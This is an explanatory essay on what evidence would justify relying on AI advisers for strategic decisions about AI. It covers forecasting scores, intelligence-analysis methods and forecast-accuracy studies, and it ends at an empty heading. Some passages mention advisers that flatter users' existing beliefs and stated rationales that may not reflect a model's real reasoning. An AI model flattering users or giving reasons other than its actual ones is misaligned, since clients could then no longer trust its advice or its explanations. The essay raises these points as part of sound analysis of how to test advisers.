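# What evidence would justify relying on AI advisers for strategic judgment about AI

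## What strategic advice about AI is, and what it means to test an adviser

Strategic judgment means judging which course to take when the stakes are high, causes are hard to separate, and feedback comes slowly or never. Decisions about war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) all require it. In the case of AI, these decisions include whether to slow its development, what to regulate and which risks to take seriously. Leaders, developers and researchers may come to ask AI systems these questions. An AI adviser is an AI system whose forecasts, assessments or recommendations a person or institution requests and acts on. People disagree about what would justify trusting such a system. Some would examine its method, and others would check how its past forecasts scored. Still others think advice about AI needs extra proof because the adviser or its maker has a stake in the answer.

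One policy question from late 2026 is whether a government should require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which made speed limits one of five principles for AI legislation. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, until no human follows what is going on. He suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) connected this gap with pressure from investors and rivals.

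### What an answer has to contain

An adviser would have to start from facts, some of which are estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated Anthropic's current rate of progress at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Forecasts are another kind of strategic advice. Lifland and his co-authors write for the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI development might unfold. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. A few months earlier, the boldest of them had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development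 by much. A mandatory wait would be a deliberate slowdown, so a government considering one needs a conditional forecast instead, which is a probability or estimate for an outcome if someone makes a certain decision.

Two such estimates appeared within days of Amodei's essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, each calculated how much a waiting period would delay later milestones.

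| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock say the delay is modest because researchers would meanwhile carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of numbers don't independently confirm each other, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and an error there would affect the whole table. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

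An adviser that had all of this right would still have no answer, because someone has to decide what four months are worth. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, an example of how delay can also harm people. He opposes a pause in AI development because he thinks that it is infeasible, that the benefits of AI are great and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. Much of their disagreement is about prediction. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, whereas Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. But some of it is about how much risk is tolerable and who should bear it. People can also agree on a fact and still reach different conclusions.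 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's claim that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard of safety that Anthropic holds up to its rivals "woefully inadequate".

The answer "yes, require the wait" combines facts, forecasts, conditional forecasts and values. A minister could accept every probability in the advice and still reasonably reject the recommendation. Anyone testing the adviser has to know which of these the test covers.

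### Who wants AI advisers, and why

The most ambitious case for AI advisers concerns strategic advice about AI itself. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that they could help humanity avoid an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", by which he means AI progress that accelerates once AI systems design their own successors. He assumes that people trust their AI advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and that different advisers and people have enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. Given all three, he says, the advisers would counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was a real danger, and people could coordinate around the advice.

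Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In one, members of the public each consult an adviser, learn that nearly everyone else is reaching the same conclusion, and a large majority comes to oppose the race. In the other, governments that might otherwise sabotage each other's AI projects come to understand their strategic situation and reach a stable agreement. He insists that nobody should build an adviser to push a chosen policy, because people would immediately stop trusting it.

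This argument depends almost entirely on its "if and only if." An adviser with reliable methods will tend to warn of real dangers and stay quiet about unreal ones, which is close to what "reliable" means. The second premise is the hard part, as Goldhaber says. He assumes that advisers will produce good answers but doubts whether anyone can validate them. He also worries about advisers that flatter their users' existing beliefs and developers with a commercial reason to play down catastrophic risk.

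Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three more modest tools in *Design sketches* (2026). The first would turn a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones and give probabilities for them. The second would run hundreds of written simulations of a proposed intervention, with a "game master" system judging the result of each move. The third would search public records to explain what organisations are doing and why. Forethought wants these tools because it thinks humanity is heading towards advanced AI with very little understanding of its path or its options, and that progress may become too fast for people to follow unaided.

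Such tools may be feasible, because much respected strategic commentary rests on careful analysis of public information, which software can read. But Forethought acknowledges that the results are hard to check. Short-term forecasts resolve, and developers can train on the outcomes, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Tests on historical cases, consistency checks and comparison with experts all help, but none fully distinguishes an adviser that has learned how the world works from one that tells coherent stories. Past frequencies are also least useful for some of the most important questions.

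### Four degrees of reliance

Relying on advice means letting it change a decision without checking its substance independently. That comes in degrees, and the waiting period shows how far apart they are. A ministry could use an AI adviser as:

1. A source of ideas. Officials ask for objections to the rule, or loopholes in it, and judge each suggestion on its merits. A bad suggestion costs them an afternoon.
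2. A second opinion. Officials reach their own view first and then compare. Disagreement sends them back to the evidence. Agreement makes them more confident, and if they have not looked into the adviser's reasons, that added confidence is reliance.
3. A default that people may override. The adviser recommends 75 days, and 75 days it is unless somebody objects. The official who objects needs time, a reason and some nerve.
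4. A delegate. The adviser sets the length of the wait for each new model, and officials find out afterwards. Amodei's proposal gives an agency discretion to extend the wait; an agency could hand that discretion to a machine.

The evidence needed rises steeply down this list, because fewer people are in a position to catch an error before it has consequences. It depends on how people use the advice, whatever the official arrangement. For example, an adviser that is officially a "second opinion" has become a default if nobody has contradicted it in two years.

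Even the first degree has a drawback. A commenter on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a shorter version of the design sketches, has experience of scenario planning and argues that its main value often lies in getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, rather than in the output. If software does the thinking, the commenter warns, decision-makers may lose the skill and may consider only the options the computer listed. This is one practitioner's view, without data behind it, but no test of the adviser's accuracy would detect the harm it describes.

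### Looking right and predicting well

Suppose the ministry receives two briefings on the waiting period that reach opposite conclusions. Both are fluent and well sourced, and both discuss the alternatives carefully, so the ministry can't use these qualities to choose between them.

In measurement theory, a method or test has face validity if it looks as if it should work. In *Position*, a paper on using measurement theory from the social sciences to evaluate AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) call face validity inherently subjective and say that other evidence should supplement it. One such kind of evidence is predictive validity, which a test has if higher scores go with better results outside the test.

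GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, illustrates both face validity and predictive validity. It has face validity because it looks like a measure of scientific reasoning, with questions so hard that experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, asks whether the claim someone makes from a test matches what they actually tested. It concludes that a high GPQA score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, not the claim that it reasons at graduate level in general. For the broader claim, it suggests checking whether scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and following the model's later performance across scientific fields. If models with high scores also did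 better on those measures, GPQA would have predictive validity for that purpose.

A model's score on a test may not predict how well it does on other tasks that seem to need the same ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined whether 23 models' scores on four popular tests of common sense predicted their performance on eight other tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge, such as tracking what a character falsely believes or recognising sarcasm. Once size, model family and general ability were controlled for, the common-sense tests consistently helped predict only a few of the eight tasks, including false beliefs but not sarcasm. Revised versions of the four tests, two with problematic questions filtered out and two with the questions reworded, mostly ranked the models in the same order and predicted no better. Some of the eight tasks had only a few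 dozen items and all the models were open-weight ones of moderate size, so the exact pattern may not hold for the strongest systems. The result is still a useful warning for anyone designing a test of strategic advice, because fixing a test's known flaws may not make it better at predicting performance on other tasks.

### Scoring a forecaster

Testing predictive validity requires comparing an adviser's predictions with outcomes. The most developed method comes from forecasting and measures calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an adviser is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

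Calibration and discrimination can occur separately. If the answer to 70% of a set of questions turns out to be yes, an adviser who says 70% for every question is perfectly calibrated but gives clients no way to tell which answers will be yes. A second adviser who says 60% for every event that later happens and 40% for every event that doesn't discriminates perfectly, but is badly calibrated because the forecasts are far too close to 50%. Most clients would be better off with the second adviser once they learned to read 60% as yes and 40% as no.

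The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and the checking of weather forecasts, captures both properties in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Here are three invented forecasts, scored by hand:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
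| A legislature holds a hearing on waiting periods by June | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A second AI company adopts a wait by June | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| A government enacts a mandatory wait by December | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.163. This forecaster did better than one who said 0.5 every time, who would have scored 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Had the third forecast been 0.9, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.313, which is worse than saying 0.5 every time.

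The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but announces $q$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. A forecaster who moves $q$ away from $p$ to please the client can therefore only make the expected score worse.

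A Brier score means little until one knows how hard the questions were. *How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions*, a study of scientists predicting the fate of their own submissions, offers a handy illustration: if a quarter of papers get in, predicting 25% for each of them scores 0.1875, with no insight into any particular paper. For events that happen 5% of the time, the same trick scores 0.0475. An adviser that boasts of a score of 0.05 may simply have answered questions about rare events. A standard decomposition, which *How to measure metacognition* sets out, makes the dependence explicit:

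$$\text{Brier score} = O + C - R.$$

$O$ is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster cannot control. $C$ is the calibration error. $R$, the resolution, is closely related to discrimination, and it grows as the forecasts sort events into groups that differ in how often they happen. In the table, one event in three occurred. A forecaster who said one third each time would have had $C = 0$ and $R = 0$, and so a score of $O = \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.222$. The forecaster in the table did better, though three forecasts are far too few to show skill.

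The formula also gives every question the same weight, so a miss on the committee hearing counts as much as an equal miss on whether AI development runs out of control. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes the same problem in medicine.

### Why intelligence analysis is a useful comparison

Governments have relied for decades on advisers whose work they could not easily check. Intelligence analysts piece together evidence that may be missing or irrelevant, from sources of varying credibility, on matters where a mistake can do great harm. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* lists among their typical tasks judging how strong a hostile state's military will be in five years, on its current path or under sanctions. That is a conditional forecast of the same form as the one about the waiting period.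 Governments can seldom redo the analysis, and even grading it is hard. *Better Together*, by Marcoci and colleagues, describes the American intelligence community's official scale for the quality of analytic reasoning, which has nine criteria with detailed notes on each. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* reports that when Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people could apply the standards consistently, single raters were unreliable, and dependable grades required a group of three or more.

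The profession also has a history of trusting methods before testing them. These include structured analytic techniques, set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and reduce bias. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the profession relied on the "common sense" of prestigious insiders instead of systematic testing, and that some approved practices could well be making analysis worse.

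The comparison between AI advisers and human analysts is imperfect. An AI system should be easier to test, because it will answer the same question a thousand times with the evidence reordered or the wording changed, which no analyst would do. But its record is harder to rely on than that of an analyst who will still be there next year, because the developer may replace the model within months and clients would have to guess how much of the old record applies to the new one. A ministry that asks a commercial AI system about mandatory waits is also consulting the product of a company that the rule would bind.

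## The view that a sound method earns trust

Some people judge an adviser by its method, because a ministry that cannot wait years to see whether a forecast comes true can still read the reasoning behind it. They ask whether the adviser considered alternatives, named its sources and assumptions, and reached its conclusion by steps someone else could follow. Intelligence agencies have the longest experience with this approach, and their official standards for analysis are based on it.

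### From Kent's odds to Directive 203

Sherman Kent was a Yale historian who joined American wartime intelligence in 1941 and worked at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1950 to 1967. Davis (2002), in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, writes that if intelligence analysis has a founder, it is Kent. Kent had taught undergraduates to test whether a source was authentic and then curb their own prejudices, and he expected the same of analysts.

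Kent's best-known reform began with a misunderstanding. In March 1951 the agencies' joint estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and was jolted when Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to such phrases, including about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain". Some people laughed at it, while others, whom Kent called the poets, objected that it gave language a bogus precision. He gave up hope of a fixed vocabulary.

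Richards Heuer, a CIA officer of a later generation, worried more about analysts who settle on one explanation too early. Mandel and Tetlock trace this concern to the case of Yuri Nosenko, a defector from the Soviet KGB. A string of suspicious events seemed to show that Nosenko was a plant, and Heuer concluded that American intelligence had not tried hard enough to explain them in other ways. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles for CIA analysts based on findings from cognitive psychology, which were later released to the public as the book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He and others also devised the first structured analytic techniques, the most famous of which is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

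These techniques were optional until two failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. It required the new Director of National Intelligence to make sure agencies did "alternative analysis" where appropriate, and to assign someone to check that finished reports met "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Mandel and Tetlock write that the act mandated structured techniques. That goes further than the act's provisions on analysis, which name only one such technique, "red-team analysis", and give it as the common term for alternative analysis.

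The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and replaced in 2015. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". Accuracy is the eighth of its nine tradecraft standards. Others require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and say what future signs would change their minds. The directive also includes a revised version of Kent's table, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%.

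### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have enough. The trouble is that the same evidence often fits other answers as well. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps to prevent this. To see them at work, suppose that a government has imposed a 75-day wait before a company may use a new AI model in its research, and that officials want to know whether the company is obeying. (The case is invented.)

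1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members think differently. The officials write down three: the company is obeying, it is secretly using the new model, or it is getting round the rule with a second model that is almost as strong.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things that one would expect to see but doesn't. No employee has reported a breach, and that goes on the list.
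3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis. The company's assurance that it is obeying fits all three, because a cheat would give it too, so it has no "diagnostic" value.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword or merge hypotheses, add whatever is missing, and move items without diagnostic value to a separate list.
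5. Now work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items. If everything rests on the company's computing logs, could someone have altered them?
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Say in advance what would change the assessment, such as a sudden jump in the quality of the company's published research.

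Step 5 is the most disputed. Heuer's reason for it is that anyone can draw up a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas evidence that clearly contradicts one is rare and valuable. In a common version of ACH, analysts rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and then add up only the negative ratings. Suppose five items get these ratings:

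- Hypothesis A: {2, 2, 2, 2, −2}, for an inconsistency score of −2
- Hypothesis B: {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}, for an inconsistency score of −1

B wins, although four of the five items fit A very well and B has almost nothing in its favour.

Probability theory has its own procedure for this problem, Bayes' rule. Start with the odds of A against B before the evidence. Then, for each item, multiply by the probability of seeing it if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true:

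$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid B)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(E_5 \mid A)}{P(E_5 \mid B)}$$

ACH ratings are not probabilities, so a comparison requires made-up probabilities. Here, a rating of 2 stands for a probability of 0.9, 1 for 0.7, 0 for 0.5, −1 for 0.3 and −2 for 0.1.

| Item | Probability if A | Probability if B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
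| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The ratios multiply to about 2.5. If A and B were equally likely at the start, A now has a probability of about 71%, so ACH has ranked the less likely hypothesis first.

The result depends on the numbers, and with some numbers Bayes' rule agrees with ACH. If the fifth item would turn up less than about 4% of the time under A, B comes out ahead under Bayes' rule too. Ignoring favourable evidence does little harm when the unfavourable evidence comes close to a refutation. The multiplication also assumes that the items are independent under each hypothesis. If the first four all come from the same informant, they should count roughly as one item. The ratios then multiply to about 0.6, and B leads again. An analyst who has been misled by four reports of a single rumour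 has good reason to distrust a large count of favourable items. But these are special cases, and the ACH score is the same whether or not they apply. The score also ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with, unless the analyst enters that as an item.

Defenders answer that Heuer never claimed ACH would meet this standard. He describes the count of minuses as a rough ranking and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision". He also suggests that analysts might fill each cell with the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the number Bayes' rule needs. He does promise an audit trail, so that colleagues who disagree with the conclusion can find the cell they dispute and argue about that.

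This reply to the complaint about arithmetic is fair, but it weakens the audit trail. An analyst who disagrees with the matrix is supposed to add the missing factors until it matches their best judgment. This may help an honest analyst discover a hidden premise, but a stubborn one will end up with a matrix that justifies their original view, and a reader would have trouble telling which had happened.

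### Why judge the method and not the results

The case for judging reasoning doesn't depend on ACH's scoring rule. Much of it rests on how little a client can learn from results. In December 2009 Heuer spoke to a National Academy of Sciences committee that wanted to know whether structured techniques worked. The blog Sources and Methods reproduced his main points in *Heuer* (2010). Testing for accuracy, he said, assumes that someone can measure the accuracy of intelligence judgments. For many questions nobody can, and even an election forecast, which resolves within months, is usually a probability that a single result can't prove wrong. Strategic questions are also few. A perfectly calibrated adviser who gives three unrelated events an 80% chance each will see at least one of them fail to happen about half the time, so a client who dismissed advisers after one bad miss would soon have dismissed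 most of the good ones.

Clients also need reasons that they can inspect. A minister has to defend the length of a waiting period to a legislature, and "the system has a good record" is a weak defence. A bare recommendation of 75 days mixes forecasts with value judgments. If the adviser sets out its reasoning, the minister can accept the forecasts but apply different values.

Officials can also look for faults in the reasoning straight away, whereas they have to decide on the waiting period before anyone knows how it will turn out. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998, which surprised American intelligence agencies that had reported no indication India would test soon. Heuer argues that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses would have made them consider that India was hiding preparations for a test, and then ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if it were. The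 same question is useful to a ministry that hears there is "no evidence" of an AI company breaking a rule. But Heuer chose the case after the tests had happened. Analysts who always took concealment seriously would also have raised some false alarms, and he doesn't estimate how many.

Inspecting an adviser's work gives better grounds for rejecting the adviser than for relying on it. If a briefing on waiting periods never considers that companies might evade the rule, a reader can tell that it is defective before the outcome is known. But a briefing without visible defects may still be wrong. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind Directive 203: people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The first is in some doubt, since Marcoci and colleagues found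 that single raters applied the standards unreliably. The third, which is a claim about results, matters most to a client.

Heuer had mixed views on testing. He told the committee that he would love to see the techniques tested and that the agencies' experience of using them was not an adequate test. When members of an association of intelligence teachers suggested an experiment on ACH in August 2010, he was less enthusiastic in his reply, which Mandel and Tetlock reproduce. He thought common sense could establish that assessing the inconsistency of evidence generally improves analysis, and that starting from several hypotheses works better than weighing the pros and cons of one. "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" he asked. If an experiment did not replicate exactly how analysts use ACH, he would be inclined to "ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment".

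He set the condition because he believed that the techniques work best in groups, and most experiments test people working alone. But agencies use ACH in many ways, so almost any experiment with unwelcome results would fail to match at least one of them. The second point is also much more plausible than the first. Hardly anyone would object to considering several explanations, whereas the example with hypotheses A and B shows how a focus on inconsistency can mislead. Critics of untested tradecraft think that agencies should have insisted on experiments before adopting either practice.

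### What RAND found in finished reports

Researchers can study the techniques without an experiment by reading what analysts produce with them. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a pilot review of this kind by Artner, Girven and Bruce. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* examined 63 reports and found structured techniques in 18. They appeared in 6 of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, in 4 of 14 products from the National Intelligence Council (two of them only in a box or an appendix), and in 8 of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013. Ten years after the reform act, most of these reports showed no sign of the methods that the agencies were promoting. In almost all of the reviewers' interviews, managers and specialists in analytic methods said that many analysts found the techniques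 too time-consuming.

The reports that used them covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The others were often expert and useful, but they tended to rest on the unexamined assumption that current trends would continue. The difference is important for a reader who has to prepare for surprises.

This finding is weaker evidence for the techniques than it sounds. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique in the sample, and a report built around several scenarios will discuss several outcomes almost by definition. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many plausible outcomes. The reviewers judged quality themselves, from a small sample that they considered too limited for general conclusions, and some analysts may have used techniques without mentioning it. None of the 18 reports was listed as using ACH. Most importantly, neither the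 review nor the agencies' own quality reviews examined whether the reports were accurate, so a report could earn good marks for its reasoning without anyone checking whether it had been right.

The review also casts some doubt on the audit trail. Most of the 2013 papers with alternative scenarios didn't explain how their authors had arrived at them, so readers couldn't tell whether the scenarios came from a structured exercise or from one analyst's intuition.

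### Asking an AI adviser to show its reasoning

A client could hold an AI adviser to much the same standards as a human analyst. For example, if an adviser following Directive 203 quoted Lifland's estimate of how far a waiting period would delay the automation of white-collar work, it would have to state the source of the figure, the assumptions behind it and what early sign would show it to be wrong. A reader can check each of these statements, and the estimate would be much less useful to the client without them.

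A stricter approach makes the AI system follow a fixed procedure. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, propose this for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their design has two layers. In the lower layer, a model does small tasks such as suggesting options or estimating how strongly one factor affects another. In the upper layer, an established method of analysis combines the model's answers by explicit calculation. They call the boundary between the layers the "explainability barrier". People can inspect everything above it but not the model's reasoning below it, so the design aims to move as much of the decision as possible above the barrier.

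One of their methods is Question-Option-Criteria analysis. Several copies of the model, each playing a different stakeholder, propose options and criteria. The system merges the lists, the copies weight the criteria and score each option, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. Here is how that might look for the waiting period, with invented scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Weight | 14 days | 75 days |
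|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk of losing control of AI | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Keeps the lead over rival states | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Companies are likely to comply | 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.7** | **6.2** |

With the table's original weights, 75 days scores highest. If a minister who cares more about the lead over rivals changes the first two weights to 0.4 each, 14 days wins by 6.2 to 5.8. This is an advantage over a fluent essay, because the minister can see that the recommendation depends on a value judgment and can make that judgment personally. The calculation also guarantees that the total follows from the entries, whereas an essay's conclusion may not follow from its argument.

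The scores in the table are harder to check. With the original weights, if the model had given the 75-day wait a 6 for lowering risk instead of an 8, the total would have been 5.2 and the shorter wait would have won. Readers can't inspect the process that produced the 8. The model can add a sentence to justify it, and readers can check the facts in that sentence, but it may not describe how the model actually arrived at the score. The table also leaves out any option that no copy of the model proposed. Having the copies play different stakeholders may not help much with this, since they share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Jansen and Pehlke report that their prototypes reproduced key elements of human reasoning in cases such as an online organisation's investment decisions. That is some reassurance, but agencies wanted structured techniques in the first place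 because human analysts made errors.

A displayed rationale lets a client check sources and arithmetic, spot missing alternatives and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends. It can't establish that the estimates are accurate, or that the stated reasons are the adviser's real ones. A client can partly test whether the reasons are real by changing one and asking again. If the adviser says that its advice depends on a rule starting in January 2027, the client can ask what it would advise if the rule started in 2029. If the recommendation and the adviser's confidence stay the same, the start date probably didn't affect the advice. This test is quicker with an AI system that starts afresh each time than with a human analyst, who will remember the first answer.

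A careful-looking rationale is also weaker evidence of careful work when it comes from an AI system. A human analyst who fills in a large matrix has at least spent days with the evidence, whereas an AI system can produce one matrix in minutes and another supporting the opposite conclusion just as quickly. A ministry could ask for both and give them to subject experts without saying which one supports the adviser's original answer. If the experts can't find a flaw in either, the reasoning gives the ministry no grounds for preferring that answer.

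## The view that only a scored record earns trust

When two briefings are equally well argued, a ministry can still ask which adviser has been right more often. Some psychologists think it should ask that first. David Mandel, a scientist at Canada's defence research agency, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, have scored large numbers of political forecasts. Their criticism of intelligence methods starts from the observation that most good ideas fail when tested, so they would judge a method or an adviser by its results.

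### Ideas that seem good

Mandel objects to what he calls the "goodness heuristic", in which someone thinks of a technique, decides on reflection that it seems good, and uses it as if it were. Mandel and Tetlock say this relies on a very optimistic guess about how many such ideas work. Even a reasonable guess about what works can be far off. For example, expertise in a subject doesn't always improve forecasts about it, although most people choosing a forecaster would look for it. Cancer researchers with expertise in a topic were no better at predicting whether experiments on it would replicate, and the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research did no better inside their specialty than outside it.

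They also object that agencies' training on bias warns analysts against overconfidence but almost ignores underconfidence. The warning might make analysts think harder, but it might only make them move every probability towards 50%, and the forecasts of analysts who were already too cautious would then get worse. A developer who tells an AI adviser not to overstate its confidence runs the same risk. Correcting a bias requires knowing its direction and size, which takes a record of forecasts and outcomes.

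Besides bias, another source of error is noise, the random variation in how different people, or the same person on different days, judge the same evidence. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that structured techniques add noise, because a procedure with many steps leaves many small decisions to the analyst. In ACH, for example, nobody tells analysts what it means for evidence to be "consistent" with a hypothesis. One may estimate how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and a third how much the two resemble each other.

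Some invented numbers show how this could cancel out a real improvement. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60%, and unaided analysts say 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A technique brings the average down to 65%, but the analysts apply it so differently that the standard deviation rises to 20 points. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation:

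$$\text{before: } 0.10^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.02 \qquad \text{after: } 0.05^2 + 0.20^2 = 0.0425$$

The technique has halved the bias and more than doubled the error.

Most of this is conjecture, as Mandel and Tetlock acknowledge. They offer hypotheses about how approved practices could be doing harm, and a critic's plausible hypothesis deserves no more trust than anyone else's. But their argument shifts the burden of proof, because agencies tended to assume that an imperfect technique was better than nothing, and nobody had shown that. Analysts without a technique can also still think carefully, so the alternative is rarely nothing.

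In the magazine Policy Options in 2014, Mandel described the choice as between two kinds of accountability. Directive 203 makes analysts accountable for their process. Managers could also make them accountable for outcomes by keeping score, which intelligence organisations hardly ever do.

### Fifteen hundred Canadian forecasts

One exception was a division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its director, Alan Barnes, had followed Sherman Kent in giving his analysts a fixed set of terms with numerical equivalents. "Very unlikely" meant 10%, for example, and "almost certain" meant 90%. The division recorded the numbers internally but left them out of its finished reports. Barnes had already begun tracking outcomes when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

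In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 3,881 judgments from reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. They excluded the quarter that explained events instead of predicting them, and the 15% that were conditional forecasts. About 16% of the remaining forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into a number. Of the forecasts that could be given a number, about a fifth described the event too loosely to tell clearly whether it had happened. A few further exclusions left 1,514 forecasts, or 39% of the original judgments. Two experts from outside the analysts' division decided the outcomes, and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both coded.

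The analysts did very well. Some 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The events split roughly 60 to 40 between the two outcomes, so somebody who always backed the commoner one would have been right about 60% of the time. The Brier score was 0.074, made up of the variance of the outcomes ($O$), the resolution ($R$) and the calibration error ($C$):

$$O - R + C = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

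A forecaster who gave the overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' ability to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't lowered that score by 0.182, or 76%, while imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016. For the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, the reduction from this ability was about 20%. Senior analysts made the distinction better than junior ones, so experience seems to have helped, although it had made no difference in Tetlock's study.

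To test how much the missing forecasts matter, Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous ones back in, counting partial occurrences as 0.75, unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial non-occurrences as 0.25. The Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead treated vague words such as "might" as forecasts of 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the first check penalizes possible misses lightly. If an analyst says 90% and the coders record the outcome as unknown, the squared gap is 0.16, compared with 0.81 for a clear miss. Scoring also gives an adviser a reason to be vague about hard questions. These analysts may not have felt that pressure, because nobody had been publishing their scores. A client who wants to score an AI adviser can avoid the problem by writing the questions and requiring a number for each.

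### Correcting a cautious forecaster

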